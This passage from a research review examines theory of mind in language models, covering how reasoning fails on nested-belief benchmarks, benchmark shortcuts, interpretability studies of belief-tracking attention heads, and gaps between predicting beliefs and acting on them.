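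The ToMATO result may partly reflect how Shinoda and colleagues built the test, though nobody has checked this. The wrong options are thoughts the same character had at other moments, so several may seem plausible, and a model that deliberates may reject the obvious one.

### Overthinking and matching to options

Gong and colleagues' first explanation is that reasoning collapses when it goes on too long. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly long, most often 8,000 to 10,000 characters. Question difficulty could explain this pattern, since hard questions produce both longer responses and more errors, so the researchers varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions the same. On Hi-ToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. On the other two benchmarks, reasoning effort made little difference.

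They also interrupted the Qwen3 models after a fixed number of tokens and made them answer. Stopping the 8B model at 1,500 tokens raised its Hi-ToM score from 48.1% to 70.6%, well above its score without reasoning.

The second explanation is that reasoning models work backwards from the answer options, looking for a reason to pick one, instead of working out the answer from the story. Removing the options normally makes a question harder, but when Gong and colleagues removed them from Hi-ToM, R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%, and that of Qwen3 8B with reasoning rose from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

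The researchers designed an intervention for each problem. Slow-to-Fast counts how often the model writes "wait", which tends to come before another round of checking, and at the third "wait" it inserts an instruction to answer by intuition. This raised the Hi-ToM score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs from 57.1% to 70.1%, but Qwen3 32B gained only 0.2 points. Slow-to-Fast made little difference on ToMBench, apart from a three-point drop for one Llama model.

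Think-to-Match also hides the options until the model has finished thinking. It improved scores on Hi-ToM but didn't help on the other benchmarks, where a question can have many reasonable answers. In one *ToMBench* story, a model inferred that a girl smiled at her friend to agree to go to the park, but that wasn't one of the options. Seeing the options can therefore distract a model when a question has one definite answer, but the model may need them when the question is vaguer.

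Gong and colleagues recommend moderate reasoning that adapts to the question. They point out that Qwen3 32B solved different fourth-order questions with and without reasoning. It got 58 right in both modes, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. Choosing the better mode for each question would have given 146 correct answers out of 240, or 61%. But an unreliable model may get different questions right from one attempt to the next, so these results don't show that each mode has its own strengths.

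### Were some answers cut off?

Gong and colleagues capped output at 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed it. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so the cap is about 8,200 characters, close to where R1's errors cluster. A model that reaches the cap while still reasoning never gives an answer. If the researchers scored such responses as wrong, some of the apparent collapse came from unfinished answers rather than bad reasoning.

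This is an inference from the lengths, and the paper doesn't settle it. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the researchers scored cut-off responses or which models accepted the cap. In the appendix's pseudocode for the two interventions, the program stops at a maximum length without prompting for an answer. However, the researchers describe the models in their main comparison as "unconstrained", which, taken literally, would rule out this explanation.

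Several of these findings could be explained by responses being cut off at the token limit. Higher reasoning effort and higher-order questions both use more tokens, so more responses would reach the limit. Interrupting the model or using Slow-to-Fast makes it answer before then. Removing 15 options leaves the model less to check, so it would probably use fewer tokens.

Qwen3 8B did best on Hi-ToM with a limit of 1,000 or 1,500 tokens (the paper gives both figures), while Qwen3 32B did best with 2,000. If a limit helped only by ensuring that the model answered before reaching the cap, the 8B model should have done at least as well with 2,000 tokens as with a lower limit. Longer reasoning may therefore have hurt its performance too. Gong and colleagues could separate the two effects by reporting how many responses had no final answer, or by repeating the test with a much higher cap.

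The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than its length. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer, though the researchers built the tasks to have this effect. But on Hi-ToM, RecToM's long, structured record of each character's beliefs brought GPT-5.4 to 100%.

### Why reasoning can still help with altered stories

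De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning models handled most altered false-belief stories better, which seems to conflict with these results. But their stories were short, while Hi-ToM stories average 26 lines. Their questions were also mostly about first-order beliefs and didn't include a list of locations to choose from.

Gong and colleagues' results agree with De Haan and colleagues' on similar questions. In all five pairs, the reasoning model scored higher on Hi-ToM's first-order questions and on *ToMBench*'s questions about beliefs. Writing out the steps can stop a model from jumping to the familiar answer in a short story, while a long story with several layers of belief gives it more chances to make mistakes. De Haan and colleagues interpret the improvement as greater reliability in finding the right answer, not as a new form of reasoning about minds. That reliability may not extend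 to fourth-order beliefs.

### Training on theory-of-mind benchmarks

The models above learned to reason mainly on subjects such as mathematics and code. Other researchers have trained small models directly on theory-of-mind questions using reinforcement learning, the same kind of reward-based training that produces reasoning models. If this training teaches a model to track beliefs, the model should also do better on tests it wasn't trained on.

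Sarangi and Salam (2026), in *Can Small LLMs Learn a Robust Theory of Mind via RLVR?*, found little sign of that. The detailed results come from their 2025 preprint, *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on every combination of Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM, with 900 questions from each. They held back Hi-ToM's fourth-order questions, the FANToM questions that ask for a list of people, and all of OpenToM, a benchmark with longer stories written by a language model. The table shows two of the seven trained models:

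| Test | Before training, step by step | After training on Hi-ToM, orders 1–3 | After training on FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM, first order | 65.8% | 73.3% | 72.5% |
| Hi-ToM, second order | 48.3% | 77.5% | 37.5% |
| Hi-ToM, third order | 29.2% | 86.7% | 25.8% |
| Hi-ToM, fourth order | 34.2% | 94.2% | 30.8% |
| FANToM, choice between two beliefs | 27.0% | 18.5% | 91.5% |
| FANToM, lists of people | 43.0% | 45.8% | 40.9% |
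| OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% | 59.9% |

Training on FANToM more than tripled the model's score on the type of question it had practised, but didn't help it list which characters in the same conversations knew a piece of information. On OpenToM, all seven trained models scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, about the same as before training. In the published version, Sarangi and Salam add that scores on unfamiliar tests sometimes improved during training, but unpredictably, and gains on one unfamiliar test didn't carry over to others.

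The model scored 94.2% on fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, which it had never practised, but did worst on first-order questions, which should be the easiest. Another copy, trained only on fourth-order questions, fell from 65.8% to 35.0% on first-order ones. Sarangi and Salam concluded that the models had learned regularities in the way the program builds the stories.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified one such regularity. A model can usually answer a Hi-ToM question by naming where the object was when the outermost character in the chain of beliefs left. This rule ignores what everyone else in the chain believes, yet it gets 95% of all questions right and 99% of those at orders three and four. A model that learned it would do best on the highest orders, as Sarangi and Salam's did.

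The rule also makes Gong and colleagues' fourth-order results harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 scored 60%, 63% and 61% at orders two, three and four, although each extra layer should make the task harder. It may have used a shortcut, while R1 may have tried to track every belief and made errors. Neither team tested this explanation, but if it is right, DeepSeek-V3's higher score is not evidence of better reasoning about minds.

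### Do the benchmarks need reasoning at all?

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which here means training a model on correct answers without any reasoning. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 3,200 questions from ExploreToM and a generator of Hi-ToM stories.

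Supervised training did about as well as reinforcement learning. The long-context 7B model scored 86.5% on Hi-ToM after supervised training and 84.5% after reinforcement learning. On new fourth-order questions, which neither method had used in training, it scored 93.7% and 94.5%, respectively. Even the 0.5B model reached 88.2% on those questions after supervised training, up from 23.8%. Lu and colleagues concluded that a model may not need to simulate anyone's state of mind step by step to pass these benchmarks.

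With reinforcement learning, the smaller models largely stopped reasoning. The 1.5B model's responses became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse", although shorter responses with better answers are the opposite of what Gong and colleagues describe.

The 7B model kept writing out its reasoning. When GPT-4o mini received that reasoning, its score on the fourth-order questions rose from 30.5% to 91.8%. It still reached 77.3% when the researchers removed the final sentence, which often gave the answer. Earlier sentences may still have revealed the answer, but the 7B model seems to have learned more than a simple rule. Reinforcement learning also left the 7B model's mathematical ability intact, whereas supervised training reduced scores on a set of maths problems almost to zero.

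Lu and colleagues found that training also raised scores on ToMi. This may not contradict Sarangi and Salam's result, because ToMi and Hi-ToM both use template-generated stories about objects being moved. A rule learned on one may therefore work on the other, while OpenToM's stories vary more.

### Training without the known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues audited eight benchmarks by asking a language model to suggest shortcuts, then turning each one into a simple program and checking how many questions the program answered correctly. They also looked for words in the options that gave away the correct answer. Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM failed the audit, while the other four, including OpenToM and ToMATO, passed.

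Reasoning helped more on the benchmarks that passed. On OpenToM, Qwen2.5 7B scored 46.4% before training, 83.1% after supervised training and 89.1% after reinforcement learning with reasoning. When Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning but had the model answer immediately, it scored only 78.7%, so the rewards alone don't explain the gain.

Reinforcement learning also generalized better than supervised training. Training only on first-order questions from OpenToM raised the model's score on second-order questions from 45.7% to 74.3% with reinforcement learning and to 65.3% with supervised training. With all of OpenToM as training data, reinforcement learning raised the model's ToMATO score from 67.5% to 70.4%, while supervised training lowered it to 56.8%. When the researchers changed a detail that reversed the right answer, such as "like" to "dislike", accuracy on OpenToM fell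 by 8 points for the model trained with reinforcement learning and by 17 for the one trained with supervision.

This may explain why Lu and colleagues saw no clear advantage for reasoning. If a simple rule answers nearly every question, a model gains little by working through the story. But the comparison is limited because the supervised models never saw worked reasoning and might have done better with it. The three-point gain on ToMATO is also small, given that training on ToMATO itself achieves 90%.

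A benchmark can pass the audit and still have shortcuts. Zhong and colleagues counted a rule as a shortcut only if it beat guessing, or always giving the most common answer, by at least 20 points. Shinoda and colleagues had already found that picking the option with the most words in common with the question scores 36.8% on ToMATO, where guessing scores 25%. The results also don't extend to the deeply nested beliefs that gave R1 the most trouble, because Zhong and colleagues found no dataset above the second order without severe shortcuts.

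## What happens inside a model when it solves a false-belief task?

When Qwen2.5 14B answers a false-belief question, one group of attention heads signals that the character's belief is out of date, and a later group retrieves the answer. In November 2026, Sahin and colleagues reported that mostly the same heads are involved when the outdated record is a photograph or a copied list in a Python program. This suggests that the model solves the task at least partly with general-purpose components.

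Inside a model, each token has a long list of numbers, which a series of layers updates in turn. The layers contain attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Researchers need the model's weights to read or change these numbers, so all the results below come from open models.

### Reading, patching and steering

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a fact from a model's internal values. They run the model on many stories, record the values *x* at a chosen point, and label each story, for example by whether the character believes the ball is in the box. A linear probe learns weights *w* and a constant *b* that make the formula

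P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + *b*))

fit the labels. If the probe also gets new stories right, the values contain the information.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The model's internal values at the end of a story may still carry traces of words such as "did not see", and a probe can detect these even if nothing later in the model depends on them. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) distinguishes information that is present from information that affects a prediction, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against treating the first as evidence of the second.

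Activation patching tests whether a model's internal values affect its answer. Suppose a model answers "box" when Mia misses the move and "basket" when she sees it. Researchers copy one attention head's output from the run where she misses the move into the run where she sees it, and change nothing else. If the answer changes from "basket" to "box", that head's output influenced it.

Steering instead adds a direction, multiplied by a chosen strength. The direction usually comes from a probe's weights or from the average difference between two kinds of text, which is where the "thinks" direction in OLMo 2 comes from.

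Patching and steering are experiments in which researchers change a model's internal activations and see what happens, whereas in probing they only observe the activations. An intervention can still give misleading results if it changes the activations so much that the model malfunctions, so researchers compare its effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

### Two points of view in one model

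Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories from BigToM to look for beliefs in Mistral 7B Instruct. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and not in the other. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains, then trained one probe to predict whether Noor would think the statement was true and another to predict whether an all-knowing observer would.

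Probes could decode the observer's view from many heads. This was the easier task because the pitcher ends up holding almond milk in both versions, so the statement alone determines the answer. For Noor's view, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Noor would accept "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so her view depends on both the statement and what she saw. A linear probe can only add up evidence, so it couldn't have determined her view if the head's output had represented these two facts only separately. The model seems to have combined them before the probe was applied.

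Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads that their probes had read best. The table gives the percentage of belief questions each model answered correctly, and how often it got both versions of a story right:

| Model | Direction added | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | character thinks it true | 96% | 30% | 29% |
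| Mistral 7B | observer thinks it false | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | character thinks it true, observer thinks it false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B | none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek 7B | character thinks it true, observer thinks it false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering towards the character's belief alone did almost nothing, even though a probe could read that belief from the same heads. The combined direction worked much better in Mistral, where the share of stories with both answers right nearly doubled. In DeepSeek, it mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. The false-belief score rose by 27 points, but the share of stories with both answers right rose by only one point.

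DeepSeek's result would look like a large improvement without the true-belief column. *Decomposing Theory of Mind* (Chulo and Joshi, 2026) has this weakness because it reports only false-belief scores. Steering raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Chulo and Joshi attribute the gain to emotional processing because their probes for emotion responded more strongly during steering. But they didn't change the emotional signals separately, so they can't tell whether those signals caused the gain or merely accompanied it.

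In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) also question what a successful probe reveals. They cite work by Matteo Bortoletto and others on how brittle models' belief representations are, but their own results show a different problem. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is really red, then asked either what colour she believes it is or what colour it really is. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a probe on the colour words correctly classified every word as describing the belief or reality.

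However, when Steele and colleagues patched the part of those values that controlled the colour in the answer, answers about reality changed almost as much as answers about belief. The choice between belief and reality depended on other values, at the end of the question. Patching these switched the answer between "blue" and "red" every time, without bringing in the colour from the other story. Removing them from OLMo 2 7B cut its accuracy on questions about beliefs from 96% to 0%. The pattern held in Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 models, though only on short, formulaic texts.

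### Following one story through the layers

Steele and colleagues' texts about Anna state her belief outright. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama 3 70B Instruct finds an answer when the story describes only what people do. One of their stories goes roughly like this:

> Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer. Then Carla fills a cup with coffee. What does Carla believe the cup contains?

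The containers are opaque, and the prompt instructs the model to answer "unknown" if a character has neither filled a container nor seen someone fill it. The model gets the answer "coffee" through what the researchers call lookbacks. It places matching markers at two positions in the text, and attention heads at the later position use the match to retrieve information from the earlier one.

1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
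2. In layers 33 to 38, the values at the word "coffee" bind the three together. They contain the markers for the second character and the second object, along with the marker for the second drink.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup, so by layer 34 the markers for the second character and the second object reach the end of the prompt. Attention heads match them with the markers at "coffee" and retrieve "second drink".
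4. Between layers 52 and 56, another lookback uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the end of the prompt.

Prakash and colleagues tested the last two steps with a second story that puts Carla first and uses new drinks. She fills a cup with tea, and then Bob fills a bottle with something else. The answer to the same question is now "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the values at the end of this prompt into the model's run on the original story.

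When the researchers copied the values after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the values already contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer in either story. The values copied from those layers must therefore have represented something like "first drink" rather than a particular drink.

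If the story also says that Bob can observe what Carla does, his belief about the cup changes from "unknown" to "coffee". The model encodes this sentence in layers 10 to 23 and later looks back at it to add what Carla knows to what Bob knows. Because the story has only two characters, the researchers couldn't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves.

These experiments show that the model uses a systematic procedure that works for any names and drinks, rather than repeating a memorised answer. But the prompt also gave it the rules for when a character forms a belief. Nobody in these stories changes a drink after pouring it, so the characters lack information but aren't mistaken. Prakash and colleagues report that the same mechanism appears in two other models and with BigToM, which does include mistaken characters. Of the 15 models they screened, they chose the only three that scored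 above 80% both with and without sentences about who can observe whom, so weaker models may work differently.

The markers aren't specific to beliefs either. Earlier research had found similar ones when models keep track of which property belongs to which object.

### Damaging a few parameters

If a model had parts that served only to reason about beliefs, damaging them should leave its other abilities intact. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for parameters that strongly affected answers to false-belief tasks, excluded those most important for ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones they had found with an average value. In Llama 3 8B, they changed at most 0.003% of the parameters in each part of the network. The model's average score on Kosinski's tasks, including the true-belief controls, fell from 62% to 49%. Changing random parameters had no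 such effect.

However, the damage also made most models worse at repeating a passage word for word and at answering exam questions. Wu and colleagues traced this to the way the models encode the positions of words, which matters for any task that involves tracking a text. They found no such parameters in Jamba 1.5 Mini, which encodes positions differently, and its score rose slightly after the changes.

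The reported result for each model comes from whichever of about 25 tested settings lowered the score most, so the results overstate the typical effect. They show that performance on false-belief tasks depends on a small set of parameters, but not that those parameters are dedicated to beliefs.

### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues approached the question more directly by comparing belief stories with tasks that have the same structure but involve no minds. In each task, a record of the world either keeps an old value or reflects a change:

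| Task | The record is outdated | The record is up to date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives on. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. | Alice sees Bob move the truck, then drives on. | Where would Alice go to find the truck? |
| Photograph | A photographer takes a picture of the truck, and Bob then moves it. | Bob moves the truck, and the photographer then takes the picture. | Where does the photograph show the truck? |
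| Python | `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of list *a*. The program then changes an item in *a*. | `b = a` makes *b* another name for the same list, so the change affects both. | What is that item in *b*? |

They then built pairs of prompts and patched one head at a time, copying its output at the end of the first prompt into the same place in the second. In some pairs the prompts differed in whether the record was outdated, in others they differed in the right answer, and in the rest they differed in both. With the food truck, the three kinds of pair work like this:

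| What differs | First prompt | Second prompt | Answer to the second prompt if the head carries the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the belief is outdated | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice sees it (Elm) | Juniper |
| The right answer | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck moves from Juniper to Elm, and Alice misses it (Juniper) | Elm |
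| Both | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice misses it (Elm) | Truck moves from Elm to Juniper, and Alice sees it (Juniper) | Elm |

The first row is the most informative. "Elm" is right for both prompts, so a head that only carried the answer would change nothing. A head that signals an outdated belief should make the model look for Juniper Lane, the truck's original location in the second prompt.

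The mediation score measures how far patching a head moves the model towards the predicted answer:

*s* = log odds of the predicted answer over the right one, after patching − the same log odds before patching

For example, if the log odds of "Juniper" over "Elm" rose from −4 to −1.5, the score would be 2.5, meaning that patching this one head multiplied the odds of "Juniper" by about twelve.

The researchers calculated an average score for each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. The heads that responded to an outdated belief were mostly in layers 29 to 35, and those that responded to the answer were mostly in layers 36 to 46. The two lists of scores correlated at only 0.21, so the groups were largely distinct.

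The sum of the two lists had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores from pairs that differed in both respects, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual lists. The two groups therefore seem to have separate effects that roughly add up. Most heads have almost no effect, so the correlation depends mainly on a few dozen that do. Which layers are active doesn't fully explain the result. In a version of the analysis that set negative scores to zero, the correlation was 0.97, but it never rose above about 0.45 when the heads were shuffled within each layer. In Gemma 2 27B, the sum had a correlation of 0.99.

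The heads that responded to an outdated record were similar in all three tasks. Their scores correlated at 0.87 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

Steering gave more direct evidence that the tasks share a signal. For each task, the researchers calculated how the outputs of 22 of the belief heads differed between outdated and up-to-date records. They then added these differences to the heads' outputs on belief stories. Adding the photograph difference shifted the log odds towards the wrong answer by 23.2, compared with 20.9 for the belief difference and 15.6 for the code difference. Assigning the same differences to the wrong heads had almost no effect.

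The signal isn't identical in every task, because other transfers between tasks were weaker. The direction from beliefs had 68% of the effect of the photographs' own direction when applied to photographs, and only 36% of the effect of code's own direction when applied to code.

A shift in log odds also doesn't always change the answer. In a separate test, the researchers steered the model just before most of the answer-fetching heads. On false-belief stories, this moved the log odds by 13.5 on average, yet the model switched to the other location only 5% of the time. On true-belief stories, a shift of 5.4 made it switch 31% of the time. Before steering, the model must have favored its original answers to false-belief stories by a wide margin.

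This test also suggests how the first group influences the second. On false-belief stories, the answer-fetching heads normally attend more to the old location than to the current one, and steering reversed this. Resetting the values that determine where these heads attend removed 21% of the shift on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% for other heads. Part of the effect therefore comes from redirecting the second group's attention, but much of it comes from something else, particularly on false-belief stories.

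The first group of heads might have been signalling "first location" rather than "outdated", because the outdated answer in these stories is always the first location mentioned. The Python programs let the researchers vary the two separately. Across 144 programs, the heads' outputs depended much more on whether the list was a copy than on where the item stood. When the researchers also placed the answer at the same position in both programs, patching had almost as much effect as before. A further test that varied how the program made the copy was less clear, because the outputs followed position more closely than copying.

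### Memorised stories or machinery for minds?

These results are evidence against pure memorisation. A model that had only learned the wording or plot of Sally-Anne stories would not be expected to use the same heads for a Python list. The results don't exclude a more abstract shortcut, as Sahin and colleagues acknowledge. The rule "if the record is older than the change, give the old value" covers all three tasks. In the Maxi story, this means naming the first place if he was out during the move.

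The results also count against the idea that the model relies only on components specific to reasoning about minds. But the researchers patched heads only at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed that Alice drove away before Bob moved the truck. The model may work out what people know from what they could see using components it doesn't use for photographs and lists, and this experiment would have missed them.

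In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to design and run experiments on a smaller model, Pythia 1B, and found some evidence of more specialised heads. They gave the model a fact and someone's conflicting belief, for example that the 2026 World Cup final is in New Jersey but James believes it is in Los Angeles. Switching off one head cut the model's accuracy on what the person believes from 86% to 34%, but its accuracy on the facts only from 78% to 71%. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy on the facts to 21% and raised its accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

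So reporting a belief and reporting a fact depend on different heads in that model. But the text states what James believes, so the model doesn't have to infer it from what he saw. The first head might also pass on any claim with a source, such as a newspaper or a map, in which case it wouldn't be specific to minds.

A general signal for outdated records could also explain why OLMo 2 13B was more likely to get Anna's belief wrong when Sean was mistaken. Nobody has traced this error inside the model, and Sahin and colleagues' experiments can't show whether this explanation is right because the researchers asked about only one character's belief in each story. They suggest testing stories in which Alice and Bob hold different beliefs.

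Psychologists have used photographs to ask the same question about people. In a false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the participant has to say what the photograph shows. Deborah Zaitchik's 1990 study, *When representations conflict with reality*, examined preschoolers' difficulty with both false photographs and false beliefs.

Sahin and colleagues report that in brain imaging, the right temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain, responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, maps or signs. Researchers usually take this as evidence that people have mechanisms specialised for reasoning about minds, although Alicia Callejas and others asked in 2011 whether the comparison tests working memory instead. In 2022, Branden Bio and others found that activity in this region reflects what someone believes but not whether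 the belief is true. The pattern is nearly the opposite in Qwen's first group of heads, whose output reflects whether a record is outdated, largely regardless of what kind of record it is.

The comparison is loose because the imaging studies measured activity across a brain region, while Sahin and colleagues changed individual attention heads and measured the effect on the model's answer. People could have a brain region that responds especially to beliefs and still use a general mechanism to detect any kind of outdated record. Whether such a mechanism could count as a theory of mind depends partly on how we define the term.

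The evidence from Qwen and Gemma is also narrow. Both models date from 2024, and the researchers ran the steering experiments only on Qwen. They used three stories and one type of program. Each had a single change, and none involved beliefs about beliefs. They haven't tested whether the same heads cause a model's errors on altered stories, such as treating a character's belief as outdated when the object is in plain view.

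## Does a correct answer about a belief carry over to action?

A correct answer about a belief often doesn't carry over to action, though some newer models do about equally well at both. Models from 2024 and 2025 could recognise that a shopper didn't know her crisps were mouldy and still predict that she would report the mould. In a June 2026 test of false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question about a scene correctly in 84% of tasks, but created the same beliefs in only 34%. GPT-5 scored 77% on answering the questions and 80% on creating the beliefs.

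### One story, three questions

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, compiled 1,147 two-sentence stories about people who lack a piece of information. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket checkout. The model answers three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to know about the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (Pay.)
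3. Mary paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories leave out what anyone sees or thinks, so the model has to infer that Mary can't see into the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. A later version of the paper added newer models, including GPT-5.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
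| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

A score of 15% on the last question is much worse than guessing. GPT-4o usually called Mary's purchase unreasonable, as if she knew what the reader knows. People were more consistent across the three questions.

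The last question resembles an expectation-violation test. A model that tracks what Mary knows should treat her purchase as ordinary, while one that assumes she knows about the mould should treat it as strange. However, the question tests whether the model judges the purchase reasonable, not whether it finds the purchase surprising. People often do unreasonable things that surprise nobody, so a model could predict that Mary will pay and still judge her purchase unreasonable.

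The stories also have no true-belief controls. The character is always unaware, so a model that always answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the third would get full marks on both. GPT-4o's low score could also come from a general tendency to disapprove of buying mouldy food. A matched story in which Mary opens the can and sees the mould would show whether the model's judgment depends on what she knows.

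Gu and colleagues reminded three models of their own answers about what the character knew. This raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97% on predicting behaviour and from 25% to 84% on judging it. GPT-4o also improved on both, but reached only 42% on the judgments. Telling the models to think step by step helped less, leaving all three below 40% on the judgments.

One example shows how step-by-step reasoning can fail. Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. In its reasoning, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance "upon knowing or suspecting" that there was a snake inside, but it did not address whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

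### Can models recover the missing step?

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, investigated in October 2026 whether models lack the ability to apply beliefs or have it but don't use it reliably. They define the gap as

gap = accuracy on questions about mental states − accuracy on questions that apply them

Saxena and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.4% on SimpleToM's questions about what characters know and 27.5% on its behaviour and judgment questions combined, a gap of 71.9 points. Gu and colleagues had found a smaller gap for the same model, which scored 88% on knowledge, 39% on behaviour and 55% on judgment. Different scoring methods may explain part of the difference. Saxena and colleagues took the answer whose full text had the highest probability as the model's choice, which tends to favour shorter answers,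 while Gu and colleagues had models reply with a letter.

Reminding Llama what the character knew raised its score on predicting behaviour from 28.9% to 63.2%, closing much of the gap without any change to the model's parameters. The researchers also briefly trained a small set of added parameters on a related question and its answer, then reset them before the next test. Combined with the reminder, this raised the score to 69.7%.

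Improving on one question didn't always help with the other. When the prompt included a solved example about behaviour, Llama's score on behaviour rose to 66%, but its score on judgments fell from 26% to 14%. A model may also learn from a solved example which kind of answer is usually right, without reasoning better about what anyone knows. As Saxena and colleagues acknowledge, a higher score after such help doesn't prove that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

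The gap was much smaller on other benchmarks. On OpenToM it ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 points across the three models tested. On DynToM, which follows changes in characters' mental states over five scenes, Qwen2.5 7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions. But even with a table of the correct mental states in every scene, the best overall score on DynToM was 42%. Knowing each state was not enough to work out how the states were related. The largest of the three models had 20 billion parameters, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

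### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. A language model that can predict an opponent's next move may not use the prediction, though we usually assume that a person would. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the difference between the two abilities a "Knowing-Doing Gap".

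The researchers measured literal theory of mind by how often a model predicted its partner's next move. For functional theory of mind, they used regret, the reward a model missed by not playing the best response:

regret = Σ (*r*\*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *r*ₜ is the model's reward in round *t*, *r*\*ₜ is the reward from the best possible play, and the sum runs over all rounds.

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win scored 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, always playing paper is best and earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random would earn 0 on average, for a regret of 1 per round.

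Llama 2 70B predicted 96.8% of its opponent's moves, but its regret was 0.97 per round, almost the same as for random play. Mixtral 8x7B predicted 96.7% and had a regret of 0.54. Its regret would have been 0.05 if it had played the move that beat its own prediction. The researchers used a simple learning program as the baseline instead of people, and its regret was 0.08.

Mixtral also predicted more than 97% of its partner's moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Its regret was again much higher than it would have been if it had chosen the best response to each prediction.

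Having Mixtral predict the opponent's move before choosing its own did not close the gap, whereas in the inspection game described earlier, predicting first brought GPT-4.1's earnings up to the human level. Even when the prompt stated the opponent's actual next move, Llama 3 70B had a regret of 0.24 in rock-paper-scissors, nearly three times that of the learning program. Its regret fell to 0.10 when the researchers also told it to maximise its reward and removed the table of payoffs, so the longer prompt may have been part of the problem.

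A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed the opposite pattern. It had a regret of only 0.07 in rock-paper-scissors, although it predicted just 64% of its opponent's moves when asked. Playing the best response to those predictions would have given a regret of 0.54. The model's stated predictions were therefore a poor guide to how well it could play. Against opponents that reacted to its moves, it did well in the Battle of the Sexes but badly in the other two games.

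These experiments show that a correct prediction may not affect what a model does, but they provide less evidence about beliefs. An opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs to track, and a program can beat it by counting moves. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define functional theory of mind by how well an agent adapts, not by whether it represents anyone's mind.

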